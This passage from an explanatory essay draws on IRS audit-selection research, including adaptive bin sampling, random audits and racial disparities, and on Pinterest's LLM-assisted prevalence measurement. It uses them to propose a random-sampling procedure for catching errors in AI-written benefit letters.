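Another team added targeted audits to the data for a model that predicts changes to tax bills, and tried to correct for how the IRS had selected them. It tested the model on people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers. The team had only 943 random audits of claimants with substantial business receipts, and for this group the average prediction fell from $7,617 to $6,854, closer to the true figure of $6,195. Predictions got slightly worse for most other claimants, for whom it had 12,060 random audits. The researchers concluded that simple corrections might not be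 enough and that the IRS still needed representative data.

### One set of audits for two purposes

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether the IRS could choose a single set of audits that both recovers money and measures underreporting. They treated this as a bandit problem, in which a player chooses among slot machines and learns the payouts of only the ones he plays. Each tax return is a machine, and the payout is the extra tax an audit finds.

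In their formal version, an agency can audit K of the N returns filed each year. It tries to minimise the money it loses by not choosing the K most profitable returns plus the variance of its estimate of the average payout across all N returns. The estimate must also approach the true average as K approaches N. The returns differ every year, so the agency can't learn by auditing the same ones repeatedly and has to predict payouts from what people report.

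Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, has five steps:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find. The agency may audit a few of the highest-scoring returns automatically.
2. A formula converts each prediction r into a score, such as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(r − κ))), where κ is the K-th highest prediction. A small α makes the scores nearly equal, while a large one strongly favours the returns with the highest predictions.
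3. The agency groups returns with similar scores into bins.
4. For each remaining audit, it picks a bin with probability proportional to the bin's average score, then picks a return at random within that bin.
5. It estimates total underreporting by Horvitz–Thompson projection and retrains the model on the results.

The agency can also set a minimum probability for every bin, which works like a random floor.

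Henderson and colleagues tested the method on research audits from 2006 to 2014, treating these as the whole population. Each simulated year had more than 10,000 returns and a budget of 600 audits. They repeated the simulation 20 times with different subsets of the data.

| How the 600 audits were chosen and used | Tax recovered | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
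| Highest predictions only, estimate from the model | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from those 10% only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Adaptive bins, set to recover more | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive bins, set to vary less | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The differences in recovered tax between the first five rows could be due to chance. The simulated agency therefore lost little or no money by including some randomness in its choice of audits, though it lost most of its revenue when it audited entirely at random.

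The best estimate depends on its purpose. Estimates from adaptive bins were right on average but typically off by 25% to 31% in any one simulation. The model with a 10% random sample gave biased estimates, but its typical total error was only about 10%. Henderson and colleagues prefer the unbiased method because public agencies often need estimates with a statistical guarantee, and nobody can know in advance how biased a model will be. A private organisation might reasonably choose the model's estimate and use the random sample to check it.

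At the conference, Alan Plumley of the IRS objected that the study left out cost. Audits vary widely in cost, so an agency with a fixed budget should choose them by expected revenue per dollar spent. He said the IRS needs unbiased estimates for each line of the tax return every year, not just one total, and that its targeted audits provide very poor data at that level. Adding random audits might be cheaper than improving those data. He also wanted a comparison with the current system of separate programmes.

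In *Machine Learning May Improve Audit Efficiency, Study Finds*, Shaw reports that Henderson agreed cost mattered but warned that putting the budget first could lead the IRS to stop auditing some income groups despite misreporting in them. Cost should affect how many reviews each group gets, but no group's chance of review should fall to zero because reviewing it is expensive. Lacoste and Farooq's method for Pakistan, in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (2025), accounts for each audit's administrative cost and its effects on immediate and later tax revenue.

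Accounting for review time could lower the estimated cost of a random floor for AI outputs. Suppose a foreclosure letter takes 30 minutes to review and an address notice takes three. The 297 small reviews would then take about 15 hours, enough time for only 30 large ones, and the lost corrections would be worth about $300 a month instead of $2,900. At the IRS, however, random reviews take longer than targeted ones, because a random audit covers nearly the whole return and a targeted one often covers only a few issues.

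Random audits are also vulnerable to cuts because they recover less money. Plumley reported that the random sample had shrunk by 43% while total audits had fallen by 73%, so random audits took up a growing share of the work. He could see a case for either increasing or reducing them. Pressure to cut them has probably increased since. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the number of IRS examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026.

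The IRS has also piloted AI models to select its research audits, as GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) describes. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, asked the IRS to document how it would validate the models. In May 2025, IRS officials said work on a validation process was on hold because of other priorities.

### What random audits revealed about race

Random reviews can also help explain why a targeted system treats groups differently. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024). The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The IRS commissioner later confirmed the initial findings, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency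 in EITC Audits*.

Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. The researchers wanted to know whether a different selection rule would have reduced it, but targeted audits couldn't show what the IRS would have found on returns it never examined. The researchers therefore simulated other rules using nearly 72,000 random audits, about five years' worth at the programme's usual rate.

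A rule targeting wrongly claimed credits selected Black claimants at higher rates than other claimants, while a rule targeting the largest total underpayments selected them at lower rates. The largest underpayments came mostly from people who hid business income, and those with the most such income to hide were disproportionately not Black. The first rule gave these people too little priority because it counted only the part of their underpayment that came from the credit.

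The random audits were useful here because examiners had checked nearly everything on each return, including for errors the targeted programme didn't cover. An organisation that reviews AI outputs could run the same kind of simulation, but only if reviewers of random outputs record every fault they see. If they only complete the checklist used for high-stakes outputs, the sample will omit the same kinds of faults as the rest of the log.

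### Labelling by AI

Henderson and colleagues note that content moderators also have two jobs, removing the worst posts and estimating how much bad content is on the platform. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest makes this estimate every day, using an AI model for most of the labelling.

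The system estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to content breaking a given rule. It samples each item with a weight of C × (s + ε), where C is the item's number of views, s is a risk score from an existing safety model, and ε is a small constant that keeps every item eligible. Items with high risk scores therefore appear more often in the sample, but the system divides each item's contribution by its selection probability so that they don't inflate the estimate.

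In production, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. In a simulation, using the risk score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. But raising the score to the fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with tiny selection probabilities dominated the estimate.

The AI model receives each sampled item with a written policy and returns a label and a reason. Before Pinterest uses the model for a policy, it compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers. People then check a random part of each day's sample. Dobi and colleagues report that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human review and arrive about 15 times faster, with accuracy within about 3% of human reviewers'. Pinterest can therefore measure prevalence daily instead of monthly or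 quarterly. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, it can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a week's average.

Pinterest reported these figures about its own system and keeps the actual prevalence rates confidential. The sampling method is well established and outsiders can check the simulation, but they can't verify the savings or the accuracy in production.

False alarms are a serious problem when violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million views go to violating content. If the AI recognises 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it counts 900 real violations and 999 false ones, so its estimate is 90% too high. If the platform knows both error rates, it can correct the result:

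True rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, (0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) gives the true rate of 0.1%. Pinterest normally uses the uncorrected figure in its monitoring, but applies the correction when false alarms become numerous enough to matter.

An AI judge used to check AI-written letters may share the errors it is meant to find. Suppose a judge reads all 990,000 small outputs in the running example, recognises only 60% of the 9,900 wrong ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. People who check only the flagged outputs will find errors worth $59,400 and miss another $39,600. About one in 246 of the outputs the judge passed is wrong, so people who check 200 of them at random have only about a 56% chance of seeing even one error.

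Measuring the judge's detection rate also takes many human reviews. To estimate a rate of 90% to within ten points, reviewers need about 35 known errors. If 1% of outputs are wrong, finding that many takes about 3,500 random human reviews, or roughly a year's worth at the floor of 300 a month. An organisation can therefore use an AI judge to extend random human review, but it still needs the human reviews to know how far to trust the judge.

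The same applies to comparisons between groups. Pinterest's system can process more than a million items a day, so the 78,000 readings needed to detect a one-point gap would use less than 8% of its daily capacity. But if the judge wrongly flags women's letters one percentage point more often than men's, the results will show a gap that doesn't exist, and a bias in the other direction could hide a real one.

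### A monthly procedure

The organisation in the running example could combine these methods without increasing its main review budget. Each month it would draw 300 outputs at random from the full million and choose the other 1,700 by stake. Reviewers of the random outputs wouldn't see the stake scores. They would record every error, with its type, direction and cost, before deciding whether it was worth correcting. Otherwise a reviewer could approve a letter with a $10 error without recording it.

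The organisation then estimates the total cost of errors. Each error in the random sample stands for about 3,333 outputs, so three $10 errors project to about $100,000. Errors among the 1,700 outputs chosen by rank count at their actual cost, because those outputs represent only themselves. If one of those outputs also appears in the random sample, the organisation counts it once.

The organisation would then add the projected losses to a running total for each type of fault. Suppose the model misreads the rule on lodgers in one in 1,000 small outputs. Reviewers will see the mistake only three or four times a year, probably in different months, and might treat each case as a one-off. But three cases would bring the running total for that fault to about $100,000 over the year. The organisation can also keep a cumulative-sum chart of the overall error rate to detect a slow decline in quality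 that has no single cause.

The monthly sample is too small to compare groups, so the organisation needs to run a separate test a few times a year. Even a full year of outputs sampled under the random floor can reliably detect only gaps of about 4.7 percentage points or more, at a 50% base rate. The organisation can count simple features across all outputs by computer and run paired tests where it needs human judgement. It should repeat these tests when the model changes.

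Finally, managers need to set a rule for acting on totals before they see the results. For example, they could open an investigation whenever reviewers find the same fault twice in one month's random sample. This rule would trigger in about 80% of months for a fault that costs $99,000 a month, but in only about 4% for one that costs $9,900, so managers would rarely have to investigate a small problem. The smaller fault would eventually show up in the running total if it persisted.

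Two cases are too few to justify an expensive repair. The investigator could first search for other letters that used the same rule and review a few hundred. Pinterest similarly labels the same items again when its estimate jumps, and sends the most influential ones to experts. If the fault is real, managers can compare the projected loss with the cost of fixing it. Someone must also have the authority to change the prompt or stop that class of letters.

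### Faults that remain out of reach

This procedure can't count faults that reviewers don't recognise. The IRS has this problem even with its detailed random audits. GAO reports that the IRS's estimate of tax underreported by individuals rises from $145 billion to $278 billion after the agency adjusts for what examiners missed. The IRS had not analysed why examiners missed so much, and in 2025 it was developing a new method for the adjustment. Equitable Growth's *Doubling down on cuts to the IRS* cites research finding that random audits understate evasion by the richest Americans, who use sophisticated tactics.

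An organisation can estimate how much its reviewers miss by planting known errors among the outputs. If the reviewers find 60 of 100, it can divide its projected loss by 0.6 to account for the errors they miss. But the planted errors may be easier to notice than the real ones, and they can't include kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

Sampling outputs also misses omissions. Random tax audits start with filed returns, so they can't find people who never filed. The IRS counts nonfiling as a separate part of the tax gap. To find letters its system should have sent but didn't, a benefits office would have to sample households instead of letters and work out what each should have received.

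The procedure also misses harms that appear only outside the outputs, such as the loss of experienced staff or a user's growing reliance on an assistant. Trial days without the model and repeated interviews with users could reveal these harms, but both need their own budget.
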